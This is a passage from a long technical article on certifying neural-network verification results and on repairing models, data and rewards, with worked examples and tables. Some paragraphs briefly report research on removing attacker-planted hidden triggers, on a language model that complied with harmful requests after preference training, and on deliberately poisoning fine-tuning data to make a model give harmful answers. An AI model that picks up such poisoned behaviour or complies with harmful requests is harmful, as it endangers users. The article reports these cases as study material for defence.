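2. **Record.** It saves the tree of cases. For each final case, it saves a list of multipliers that combine the network's equations into an obvious contradiction. It also saves tighter bounds found along the way, with the rule and multipliers that justify each one.
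3. **Check.** A small program confirms that the tree starts from the right network and property, that each split covers both states of a ReLU, that each saved bound follows from a permitted rule, and that every list of multipliers produces a contradiction.

The two-ReLU network needs only three multipliers. Let r be the output of the second ReLU. Since x is never negative, the first ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the network's equation is:

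y − x + r = 0

A violation would need y > 0.6. The verifier splits on the second ReLU:

- **Off:** here x ≤ 0.5 and r = 0. The multiplier is 1, which leaves the equation as it is. Its left side is greater than 0.6 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.1, so it cannot equal zero.
- **On:** here r − x + 0.5 = 0. The multipliers are 1 for the network's equation and −1 for this one. Adding the results gives y − 0.5 = 0, which is impossible because y − 0.5 is greater than 0.1.

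The checker only multiplies, adds and compares. If a bug had changed the −1 to 1, the combined equation would have been y − 2x + 2r + 0.5 = 0. Values within the permitted ranges can satisfy this, so the checker would reject the certificate.

A result called Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. For constraints written as Ax ≤ b, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives three conditions that a list of multipliers λ must meet:

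λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

Together these conditions turn the constraints into the claim that zero is at most a negative number. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates written in exact fractions, so that the checker adds no rounding errors. The proposal is meant to work with any solver. In practice, few verifiers produce certificates. In a comparison by Cordeiro and colleagues, Marabou produced them but α,β-CROWN did not.

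### What certificates cost

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 ACAS Xu properties that Marabou had reported as holding. Recording the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. They turned off some of Marabou's time-saving components because these could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with normal use may be larger. The certificates also did not cover Marabou's initial simplification of each problem, which ran before recording began.

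The certificates contained more than 1.46 million final cases. The check failed on 77 of them, across 16 of the 113 properties. A more precise solver then confirmed Marabou's verdict in all 77 cases, each in under 20 seconds, so only the records were faulty. A failed check therefore means that the proof is incomplete, but the model may still be safe.

Marabou's original checker used rounded arithmetic and had no proof of its own correctness. Desmartin and colleagues replaced it with Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic and has a formally proved core. They proved that its use of Farkas' lemma is sound and that splits on a ReLU cover every case, but left a proof of the whole program for later. Imarabou is much slower than the original checker. On 90 properties of a robot-navigation network, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to produce a proof, which the original checker checked in 0.05 seconds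 on average and Imarabou in 106. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of this difference to data structures chosen to make proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible.

The other obstacle is the size of the certificates. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), 57 of 180 ACAS Xu runs with 16 GB of memory ran out of memory while building their certificates. The paper's method removes saved bounds that the proof doesn't need. It traces which bounds contributed to each contradiction and discards the rest, then discards bounds that contributed too little to matter. For example, if a contradiction holds by a margin of 2 and one bound accounts for 1 of that, the proof still works without the bound.

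The best method reduced average proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88% across six benchmarks, but it added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The table gives averages for four of the benchmarks. The running times also include properties that turned out to be violated.

| Task | Lists of multipliers, before and after | Checking time, before and after | Verifier's running time with minimisation |
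|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 302,000 → 53,000 | 66 → 8 seconds | 288 seconds |
| Classifying handwritten digits | 49,000 → 12,000 | 1,633 → 365 seconds | 1,406 seconds |
| Classifying sentences | 55,000 → 10,000 | 5.9 → 1.0 seconds | 15.9 seconds |
| A small test network (MaxLeaky) | 55,000 → 35,000 | 2.7 → 1.9 seconds | 60 seconds |

Without minimisation, checking a certificate for the digit classifiers took longer on average than the verifier's own run, which took 1,278 seconds. By making certificates smaller, the simplest version of the method, which only traces contributions, also eliminated all the memory failures on ACAS Xu and raised the number of runs Marabou completed from 123 to 151. These are still small networks, and the researchers chose competition benchmarks that the proof-producing version of Marabou could handle.

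### What an outsider can check

With certificates, the developer can run the long search, and an outsider can check the result with a program that the developer did not write. On ACAS Xu, this would take the outsider about 8 seconds instead of nearly five minutes. The outsider doesn't need to trust the developer's verifier, its settings or the people who ran it, because errors in any of these should produce a certificate that fails the check.

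The outsider still has to confirm that the certificate proves the right property. A valid certificate can prove a requirement that is too weak or mistranslated, so the outsider has to read the file given to the checker as well as its English description. The outsider also has to build the starting equations from the original network and property, so that an error in the developer's simplification cannot go undetected. These equations contain the network's weights, so the developer has to give the outsider access to the weights.

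The certified model must also be the deployed one. Matching cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the contents of files, can establish that two files are identical, but the deployed software may still interpret the file differently from the checker. Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX has no formal definition of its operations. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, with the words "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". If the developer converts the network to another format for deployment, the outsider has to examine the conversion too.

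A certificate also covers only the network. In ACAS Xu, for example, showing that aircraft stay apart requires a separate proof about how they move, usually in a different tool. Vehicle, the property language mentioned earlier, can connect the two proofs, but *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) lists importing the network's certificate so that the second tool can check it as future work.

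Running several verifiers and comparing their verdicts is easier to arrange than checking certificates, and it works with tools that don't produce them. Disagreement is useful because a confirmed counterexample shows which verdict is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than a valid certificate, since the verifiers may share a faulty library. On hard problems, only one verifier may reach a verdict, which leaves nothing to compare. For networks too large for certificates, an outsider can still use verifiers with separately written bounding code, but has to repeat the compute-intensive search with each one.

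## Repairing the model's parameters

How model repair works depends on the kind of parameter it changes. In a Markov chain, the parameters are transition probabilities, and a program can often solve for values that satisfy the required property. In a neural network, the parameters are weights, and solving for them is practical only under restrictions.

### Solving for new probabilities

The method for Markov chains is parametric model checking, which is ordinary model checking with some of the numbers left as unknowns. In the driving chain from the section on checking, the car had a 0.9375 probability of eventually changing lane or slowing down, below the required 0.99. On each move from "following", it reduces speed with probability 0.3 and collides with probability 0.05.

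Suppose a repair may shift an amount v from "collision" to "reduced speed". These probabilities become 0.05 − v and 0.3 + v, so their total does not change. If P is the probability of eventually reaching a wanted state, the earlier equation P = 0.75 + 0.2P becomes:

P = 0.75 + v + 0.2P, so P = (0.75 + v) / 0.8

The requirement P > 0.99 becomes v > 0.042. The smallest repair is a shift just above 0.042, which cuts the collision probability from 0.05 to just under 0.008.

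Ghosh and colleagues do the same for larger chains. They add a matrix of corrections, Z, to the matrix of transition probabilities. Each row of Z sums to zero, and every corrected probability must stay between 0 and 1. The model checker PRISM turns the property into an inequality in the unknown corrections, and an optimisation program searches for the corrections with the smallest sum of squares. Because the inequality is usually nonlinear, the program finds a local optimum, as Ghosh and colleagues noted in 2018. The sum of squares is then smaller than for similar repairs, but not always the smallest possible.

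### The car controller

In the 2016 case study, the learned controller had to slow down with probability above 0.8. The repair could use two corrections, p and q, and PRISM produced this inequality:

0.0001(1817 + 16,700p + 9,800q − 20,000pq) > 0.8

With no correction, the probability is 0.1817. The published repair is p = 0.3609 and q = 0.0601, but substituting these values gives 0.79992, just short of the requirement. The likely cause is rounding. The smallest repair only just meets the requirement, because a repair that exceeded it could be made smaller, so rounding can turn a pass into a failure. Values of 0.361 and 0.0602 give 0.8001 and pass. The developer therefore has to recheck the repaired model with the exact values that will be deployed. Aiming for a margin also helps, and a target of 0.81 would raise p only to about 0.367.

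The smallest correction that works, 0.36, is still large, since it redirects the car on 36 of every 100 occasions when the chain reaches that choice. Corrections can also add up along a route, so the probability of slowing down rises by 0.62, from 0.18 in the controller learned from the driving traces to about 0.80 in the repaired one. The repaired controller therefore no longer describes how the drivers in those traces behaved. A user who wants repairs to stay small can cap the corrections, but with a cap of 0.1 on each, the formula gives at most 0.43, and the program would report that no repair exists.

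For the requirement that the car slow down with probability below 0.1, the program reported that no repair exists. Since p = −0.05 would bring the probability in the formula down to 0.098, the limits on p and q must rule out a repair. For instance, a transition with a learned probability of 0.03 cannot be lowered by 0.05. A report of "no repair" is therefore hard to interpret without the list of limits, and a program that searches locally can also miss a repair that exists.

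### Whether the real system can follow the repair

Repairing the small driving chain reduced the collision probability from 0.05 to below 0.008. The repaired model satisfies the property, but lowering the probability in the model does not make the car collide less often. The developer can change how often the controller slows down or changes lane, but the collision probability also depends on the road, the brakes and the other driver.

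If the repair may change only the controller's choices and the probability of a collision stays at 0.05, the best repair makes the car slow down at once in all the remaining cases. This gives a probability of 0.95, so no permitted repair reaches 0.99. Either the car needs better brakes or a longer following distance, or the requirement is too strict for this situation.

Ghosh and colleagues call a state controllable if the repair may change at least one transition into or out of it. The user decides which states qualify, and the repair calculation cannot check that choice. Their 2018 example is a network of nine wireless sensors that pass a message to a base station. The learned model needed more than 40 forwarding attempts. The repair met a limit of 40 by lowering the probabilities that sensors ignore a message by 0.045 and 0.04, but no repair met a limit of 19. An engineer can make these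 changes in the real network if the sensors ignore messages because of a software setting. If the cause is radio interference, the repaired model does not describe the real network.

Someone reviewing a repaired model should therefore ask what physical or software change corresponds to each correction, and whether new measurements match the corrected probabilities.

### Solving for new weights in one layer

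The two-ReLU network from the section on checking, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), outputs 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 1. Suppose its owner now requires an output of at most 0.4 in that range.

Changing a weight affects both the slope of the output and the point where a ReLU switches on. If the second ReLU becomes ReLU(2x − 0.5), the output falls where it used to be flat, and this ReLU switches on at 0.25 instead of 0.5. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) calls this coupling. Coupling makes the output respond unevenly to changes in the weights, and finding an exact repair for even one layer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

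Their method, PRDNN, separates the two effects by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The second computes the output with the same ReLUs on, and the repair changes only the second copy's weights. The output then changes in direct proportion to the changes in any one layer, so finding the smallest repair becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

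In the example, let a and b be the changes to the weights on x in the first and second ReLU. For x above 0.5, the output is:

y = 0.5 + (a − b)x

This is a straight line, so checking its two ends is enough. At x = 0.5 the requirement gives a − b ≤ −0.2, and at x = 1 it gives a − b ≤ −0.1. The smallest total change is 0.2, and there is more than one way to make it:

- **a = −0.2:** the network meets the requirement, but outputs below x = 0.5 change too. At x = 0.4 the output falls from 0.4 to 0.32, although nothing was wrong there.
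- **b = 0.2:** outputs below x = 0.5 stay the same, but the output now jumps from 0.5 to 0.4 as x passes 0.5.

The program has no reason to prefer either, because it minimises the change in the weights and not the change in behaviour.

If PRDNN finds a repair to the chosen layer of the second copy, it guarantees that the new network gives the required output on every input the user lists, and that no smaller change to that layer would do so. If it finds none, no change to that layer can work. The user can list separate points for almost any kind of network, or whole regions for networks whose activation functions are made of straight-line pieces, such as ReLUs. In practice these regions are lines or flat surfaces, because the number of pieces grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

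A repair that covers only a line of inputs can still be useful. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a handwritten-digit classifier whose accuracy drops from 96.5% to 20% on foggy images. The line from a clear image to its foggy version contains images with every intermediate amount of fog, and a repair can guarantee the right answer for all of them. The guarantee does not extend to other digits or to a different pattern of fog.

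A later method, APRNN (2023), also uses linear programming but preserves the network's architecture. This matters because software that runs or verifies ordinary networks may not accept PRDNN's paired copies.

### Adding a patch network

Another way to limit side effects is to leave the original weights alone and add a small network that acts only near the fault. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, do this for ReLU networks with a method called REASSURE. It has three steps:

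1. Find the linear region around the faulty input, meaning the set of inputs that switch the same ReLUs on and off. The network is a simple linear function there.
2. Solve for the smallest linear correction that makes the whole region satisfy the property.
3. Multiply its effect, roughly speaking, by a support network that outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it.

In the two-ReLU example, the correction subtracts 0.1 for x between 0.5 and 1. If the support network fades out over a distance of 0.01, the output does not change for any x below 0.49. Fu and Li prove that, with a narrow enough fade, regions that don't touch the patched one keep their outputs, and neighbouring regions that satisfied the property still satisfy it.

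This protection covers only the property being repaired. In the example, the output now drops from 0.49 to 0.40 as x rises from 0.49 to 0.50. The original network's output never changed by more than 0.01 over that distance, so the repaired network could fail a robustness requirement that the original satisfied.

A proof about a repair algorithm doesn't remove the need to check each repair it produces. Fu and Li's worked example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and an output that must stay between 0 and 2. Their printed patch subtracts (x₁ + x₂)/2 in the faulty region. This lowers the highest output from 3 to 2, but at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.4 it also lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, below the permitted range. Subtracting x₁/2 + x₂ − 1/2 instead would satisfy both limits. The error doesn't undermine the theorem, but a routine check of the region's four corners would have caught it.

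Fu and Li compared their method with PRDNN, retraining, and fine-tuning, which continues training on only the faulty inputs. The table shows accuracy after the largest repair in each of three tests.

| Task | Repairs | Before | REASSURE | PRDNN | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 images | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 81.9% |
| Aircraft collision advice | 87 regions | 97.9% | 97.8% | 85.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
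| Photographs in 10 classes | 50 images | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 82.1% | 66.9% |

REASSURE's accuracy gain on the digits comes almost entirely from the 100 images it repaired. Those images came from the 10,000-image test set, so repairing them adds exactly one percentage point. Local repair prevents damage elsewhere but does not improve the network in general, and here the patches barely affected the other images and corrected almost none of their errors.

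On the aircraft network, REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds and broke none of the 79 correct regions that Fu and Li checked. PRDNN also repaired all 87 without breaking any of those regions, but it broke 8% of them in smaller repairs of 20 and 50 regions. Each REASSURE patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches would add about 5,700 to a network of about 3,000, which makes patching better suited to a few isolated faults than to a widespread one.

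The photograph classifier has about 60 million parameters, and patching it at the input would have taken too much computation. Fu and Li instead attached the patch near the end of the network, after earlier layers have reduced the image to a short list of features. The 50 faulty images are still guaranteed to get the right answer, but the guarantee about unaffected inputs now applies to features rather than to images. Two images that look very different can have similar features, in which case the patch may change the classifier's output for both.

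A patch also leaves the cause of the fault in place. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar construction to make a model "forget" a training record by forcing a wrong prediction for that record. An auditor can easily confirm the new prediction, but the original weights, which the record helped to set, are still there. Removing the patch restores the old behaviour.

### Searching for better weights

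Search-based methods give up the guarantee of correct outputs, even on the inputs used for the repair, so that they can handle larger networks and more kinds of fault. They look for the weights or neurons that seem responsible for the fault, then try many new values and keep those that correct it without spoiling too many correct answers. Arachne chooses weights that strongly affect both the output and the error, while CARE estimates how much each neuron causes the unwanted behaviour.

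*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a vision transformer with roughly 85 million parameters. Its method, RepTran, favours weights attached to neurons that are strongly active when the model makes the targeted error and whose activity varies differently when the model is right. It changed 472 weights in the last block. Each of 18 tests targeted one type of error, such as mistaking one class for another, and the team measured the results on images not used in the repair.

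RepTran corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on average and broke 1.5% of the answers that had been correct. Arachne corrected 17.1% and broke 0.2%. Much of this gap exists because Arachne changed only 11 weights on average. When Ishimoto and colleagues let a variant of Arachne change 472 weights, it performed almost as well as RepTran.

Because the targeted errors are rare and correct answers are common, the percentages also obscure how many correct answers a repair breaks for each targeted error it corrects. In RepTran's best test, it corrected 20 of 21 targeted errors but broke about 80 correct answers. In its most damaging test, it corrected about 12 of 13 and broke about 490. The repairs may also have corrected other errors, which these rates don't include. Even so, such a repair makes sense only if the targeted error is much more harmful than the new ones, which might be true of mistaking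 a stop sign for a speed limit sign but not of confusing two kinds of flower.

The same tests included PRoViT, a method that guarantees the right answer on every image in the repair set, but not on new images. The repair set here contained at most 56 targeted errors. PRoViT's best variant combines one round of fine-tuning with a linear program. On new images, it corrected 5% more errors than RepTran and broke 20% fewer correct answers, but took 51% longer. The variant that used only a linear program failed to finish within 30 minutes in five of the nine tests with 200 classes.

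*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends search-based repair to hidden triggers planted by an attacker, deliberately altered inputs and unfair decisions. The paper reports accuracy losses typically below 2%, and results up to 5.78% better than CARE's on altered inputs. For hidden triggers, the method finds the faulty neurons by comparing the model with a clean version. A company that bought the model may not have a clean version, and if it does, it could use that version instead of repairing the faulty one.

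### Repairing unfair decisions with a proof

For some properties, a repair can cover more than a list of specific inputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses individual fairness, which requires that people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender or age, get the same decision. Its method, ProF, starts from 100 records and considers all the people who are similar to someone in those records.

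ProF first uses gradient descent, the usual training method, to make the network's internal features more alike within each group of similar people. It then computes linear bounds on those features, as a verifier would, and solves for the smallest change to the last layer that gives everyone in a group the same decision. The solver also determines whether each group's decision is yes or no, so the problem has binary variables as well as continuous ones.

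Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. In all nine tests with a single protected attribute, ProF removed every unfair decision from the 100 groups. CARE left unfair decisions in 3.3% of the groups on average. The table shows how far the repairs carried over to other people.

| Measure | Before | CARE | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair cases in the full dataset | 10.56% | 4.54% | 0.43% |
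| Unfair cases among random inputs | 4.79% | 3.49% | 0.33% |
| Average loss of accuracy | | 2.37 points | 2.27 points |
| Average repair time | | 244 seconds | 18 seconds |

ProF achieved reductions of 95.93% in the full dataset and 93.16% among random inputs. These reductions were measured rather than proven, since the proof covers only the 100 groups. The proof also depends on auto_LiRPA, the library whose pooling bug caused errors in two verifiers, so an independent check of the repaired model should use different bounding code.

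A model that approves everyone satisfies this kind of fairness, because it treats similar people alike, but it is useless. On the German credit data, ProF left no unfair cases, and accuracy fell from 72.67% to 69.67%. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would be about as accurate. It is unclear from the published figures whether ProF's model does this. A reviewer should ask for the share of applicants it approves and its accuracy on good and bad risks separately.

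### When to repair and when to retrain

The table compares the guarantees. The sizes are those of the largest networks in the tests described above.

| Method | What it guarantees | Where the guarantee applies | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | The required output, if a repair exists in the chosen layer | Listed points, or listed lines and surfaces | About 60 million parameters for points |
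| REASSURE | The required output, with distant regions unchanged | The linear region around each fault | About 270,000 parameters at the input; about 60 million when patching features |
| PRoViT | The right class | Images in the repair set | Roughly 85 million parameters |
| ProF | The same decision for similar people | Groups around 100 records | Small classifiers for tables of data |
| Arachne, CARE, RepTran | Nothing | Nowhere | Roughly 85 million parameters for Arachne and RepTran |

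Direct repair is most useful when the developer cannot retrain, for example because the original data is private, deleted or held by another company. PRDNN and REASSURE need only the model, the faulty inputs and a specification of the correct outputs. Other methods need additional data. ProF used up to 500 training records to preserve accuracy, and RepTran used a separate set of labelled images to find and correct the errors.

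Repair is also useful when a fix is urgent. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that training SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, takes days or weeks. The completed repairs described here took between a few seconds and about half an hour. A developer can use a quick repair to keep a system running safely while preparing a better model.

The fault should also be narrow enough to describe precisely. A wrong instruction in one kind of aircraft encounter is a good candidate for repair, because engineers can specify the range of inputs and the correct instruction. If a classifier fails in fog because its training data contained no foggy images, correcting its output on individual images is unlikely to be enough.

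Retraining is a strong alternative to repair when the data and enough time are available. In Fu and Li's tests, it matched REASSURE on the digits and was slightly more accurate on the photographs, but after 100 rounds it had corrected only 96% of the 50 faulty images. A developer who needs the model to be right on all of those inputs can retrain it first, then repair it for the few it still gets wrong.

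## Repairing the data or the reward and training again

Retraining a model on the same data with the same objective will often reproduce the same fault. To remove the fault, the developer has to change the data or, for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the reward function. Either change affects the model only through training, so the developer has to train and check the model again to find out whether the change worked.

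### One problem inside another

Data repair contains two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training: given a dataset, find the parameters with the lowest error. The outer problem is to find the smallest change to the dataset for which the trained model satisfies the property. For repairs that drop records, Ghosh and colleagues give each record i a number pᵢ, which is 1 if the repair keeps the record and 0 if it drops it:

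choose p to drop as few records as possible, subject to M(p) ⊨ φ

M(p) is the model trained on the records that p keeps. With 1,000 records, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ choices of p, and in principle each one needs its own training run.

A Markov chain avoids this because training it only involves counting. Suppose the driving chain from the section on checking came from 1,000 recorded moves out of "following": 500 towards the left lane, 300 to a reduced speed, 50 collisions and 150 that stayed put. In that chain, one in ten of the moves towards the left lane drops back to "following", so 450 of the 500 complete the lane change. In total, 750 moves lead to a wanted state, 50 end in a collision, and the other 200 leave the car in "following", where it tries again. Only the ratio of 750 to 50 therefore affects the result. If the repair keeps a share k of the collision records and everything else, the probability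 of eventually changing lane or slowing down is:

P = 750 / (750 + 50k) = 15 / (15 + k)

With k = 1, the formula gives the original 0.9375. The requirement P > 0.99 holds only if k is below about 0.15, so the repair keeps 7 of the 50 collision records. The formula gives the result of training for any value of k without retraining. For larger models, Ghosh and colleagues write the transition probabilities as formulas in p and use parametric model checking, as in model repair.

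Deep networks have no such formula. Their final weights depend on the random starting point and the order of the data, so one dataset can produce several different models. Testing a candidate dataset can take days of training, and the check afterwards may be inconclusive. Developers of large networks therefore estimate which records matter and retrain only a few times.

### The sensor network

In the sensor network from the previous section, model repair could meet a limit of 40 forwarding attempts but not a limit of 19. Data repair met the limit of 19. In the recorded traces, 40% of attempts to forward a message succeeded and 60% failed, and Ghosh and colleagues give the learned forwarding probability as:

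0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6p)

Here p is the weight of a failed trace relative to a successful one. With p = 1 the probability is 0.4, and the optimiser's solution, p = 0.00001, raises it to about 0.99999. The paper describes p as a ratio of two probabilities of dropping a trace, but in the formula they are the shares of traces kept. If they were probabilities of dropping, this solution would remove almost none of the failed traces.

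The repair also lowered the probability of ignoring a message from 0.5 to 0.05 for two of the sensors. Both had ignored a message in half of the traces, and the repair gave the other traces about 19 times as much weight. If the repair can only drop records, it has to discard practically every failed attempt and about 95% of the ignored messages. This counts as a minimal repair because no smaller change met the limit. To rule out such a result, a user has to cap the share of records that the repair may drop.

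Data repair succeeded here at least partly because it changed the forwarding probability as well as the probabilities of ignoring a message, which were all that the model repair could adjust.

The repair removed the failures from the data, but the sensors in the real network still fail to forward a message 60% of the time. An engineer who trusted the repaired model would expect messages to arrive in far fewer attempts than they actually take.

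### When dropping records is justified

Whether a data repair makes sense depends on what the model is for. A descriptive model estimates how the world behaves, such as how often a radio link fails. Dropping accurate records from its training data makes those estimates less accurate, even if the repaired model satisfies the desired property.

A prescriptive model determines what a system will do. For example, if a controller learns to change lanes by imitating recorded drivers, the probabilities it learns determine how the car changes lanes. Removing the records of drivers who cut in too late and retraining changes how the car behaves, so the repair can be sound even though every removed record was accurate.

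Many models describe both choices and outcomes. In the driving chain, slowing down is a choice and a collision is an outcome. A sensible repair may therefore drop records of bad choices, but it must keep the records of what followed from the remaining choices. As with model repair, the user has to specify which parts the developer can control.

Dropping records is also justified when they are wrong, for example because a faulty clock logged successful messages as failures. The reason for dropping them should not depend on the property. The developer can check this by asking whether they would have dropped the same records if the model had passed. If the clock also corrupted some successful traces, the developer should drop those too, even though this makes the property harder to satisfy.

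### Using trusted items to find wrong labels

The formal definition of data repair does not distinguish wrong records from merely inconvenient ones. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) adds a small set of cases whose labels experts have verified. Its program, DUTI, looks for the fewest label changes that make the retrained model correct on these trusted items and consistent with the changed labels. DUTI flags the records it changed as suspected errors, and an expert decides which of them were mislabeled.

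This is also a nested problem. DUTI keeps it manageable by using only models whose training has a single best solution. The gradient of the training objective is zero at that solution, and DUTI uses this equation to calculate how the trained parameters would change if a label changed slightly. DUTI must still solve the training problem at every step, so the 2018 version could handle only thousands of records.

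In one test, 133 of the 400 digit images in the training set had wrong labels because a network had labelled blurred copies of them. With 160 trusted images, DUTI found the right label for more than half of the 133 in fewer than 200 suggestions. In another test, the researchers sampled 100 points from a wave and flipped one of its peaks, which made 24 of the points wrong. Three trusted points near one side of the peak were enough for DUTI to find errors across all of it. Two simpler methods found only the errors close to the trusted points.

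A test on loan decisions is harder to interpret. The researchers used a classifier trained only on applicants over 25 to label the trusted items, and they counted as wrong the 96 of 340 decisions that disagreed with it. DUTI found these disagreements better than the other methods did. But the repair follows the standard set by whoever chooses the trusted items, so the test could not show whether the classifier's decisions were fair.

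A model can also get a trusted item wrong when every training label is right. The model may be too simple for the pattern or so flexible that it fits noise, or the training data may contain few similar cases. DUTI then flags correct labels. An expert who reviews them and finds no errors knows to look for another cause. A program that applied the changes automatically would make correct labels wrong.

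### Tracing a large model's failures to its training data

For large language models, developers look for the training examples behind a fault with training data attribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes it as a search for the samples that strongly shaped a behaviour. One common tool, the influence function, estimates how a behaviour f would change if an example z counted slightly more in training:

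influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term, ∇L, is the gradient of the model's error on z, which shows how z pushes the parameters θ. H⁻¹ adjusts this push for the effect of the rest of the training data, and ∇f measures whether the resulting shift increases the behaviour. The formula only estimates the effect of retraining, so the developer still has to change the data, train again and measure what happened.

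This worked well on a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. After a training stage that uses pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, the model began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity on such requests with its activity on each of the 378,000 training pairs. They then ranked the pairs by similarity and repeated the training stage with different changes:

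| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | None found in tests of maths, instruction-following and over-refusal |
| Swap "accepted" and "rejected" on those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at maths |
| Remove the answers of the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% | No loss in maths |

The gain from swapping suggests that many of the pairs had the wrong label, but whether a label is wrong depends on the developer's policy. In one of the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response is a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance, which some developers would allow. The researchers measured the reductions on 120 prompts of the problematic kind.

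Other behaviours are much harder to remove. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) reports on seven behaviours of a newer OLMo model, using a small version of its fine-tuning with 25,000 examples. For most of them, removing the 10% of examples that attribution ranked highest worked no better than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the model retrained after filtering used the phrase as often as before. Removing bold type from the training examples did not reduce the share of answers that used it. The clear exception was refusal of harmful requests, which filtering did reduce.

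This is probably because the model had picked up most of these habits at an earlier stage, and fine-tuning only brought them out. All seven appeared to some degree even when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, although refusal did not rise above its earlier level. Repairing the data for one stage can remove only what the model learned at that stage, so a developer may have to repair an earlier stage than the one where the fault became visible.

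The same methods did work when Rosser and Lee planted the fault themselves. They trained the model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They then removed half of the examples and retrained.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
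|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

A reader that can recognise bad advice does well when half of the data is harmless, but when all of it is bad, the examples have to be ranked by how much damage they do. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of wrong career advice and repeated each experiment 12 times. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate of harmful answers only from about 45% to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on a random 5% of the examples reproduced the full effect. The most influential examples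 also differed from model to model, so a list made for one model is a weaker guide to repairing another.

*Concept Influence* (2026) found that simple filters based on internal activity, which need little compute, worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour under test, but sometimes missed the examples entirely when they were maths problems.

### Changing or adding examples

Deleting examples may also be the wrong repair. Influence functions predict the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but removing the example is a large change. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions only to choose which examples to change. It aimed to make four language models decline questions that nobody can answer. Deleting the selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, or doubling their weight, had small and inconsistent effects, some in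 the wrong direction. Keeping each question but replacing its answer with a refusal had much larger effects in the intended direction, and worked better than rewriting the same number of random examples.

When Luo and colleagues used this method to strengthen refusals of harmful requests, the best version raised one safety score from 0.79 to 0.88, but its score for handling harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25. A developer who tested only the property that had failed would have missed this loss of usefulness.

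If the model fails because it never learned something, the repair has to add data. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming with Data*, extract a map of concepts, relations and chains of reasoning from textbooks and build both the training data and the tests from it, so a failed test question can be traced to the concepts or steps that the model lacks. The system writes new examples for these, mixes them with old examples on material the model has already mastered, and trains again. One round improved every model they tested, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and general knowledge scores held up. Because failed questions guide the new examples, developers using this method should judge the result on questions not used in the diagnosis.

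In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) start with phrases that tend to appear in a model's failed attempts at a problem. They search the original training text for passages containing these phrases, train the base model on 35 million tokens (word pieces) of those passages, and repeat the later training with the same settings. This worked better than using the same amount of text found with neutral phrases in 10 of 11 comparisons. On school maths, the difference was 2.0 points. Most comparisons used a single training run, and results vary by about a point from run to run.

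The repair had an uneven effect on the diagnosed failures. One model had failed in all 56 attempts that contained "the inverse of A", but afterwards succeeded in half of 2,219 such attempts. A weaker model wrote "Let's recheck" almost four times as often as before but still succeeded in only 6% of those attempts. So a better overall score does not show that the repair fixed the fault that prompted it.

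### Repairing the reward

Reward repair leaves the data alone and changes what a controller pursues. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate it with a car that has to overtake a van. The road has 11 states, including S2, where the car hits the van, and S10, where it leaves the road or fails to return to its lane in time. They learned the reward from one expert drive by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The result was a weighted sum:

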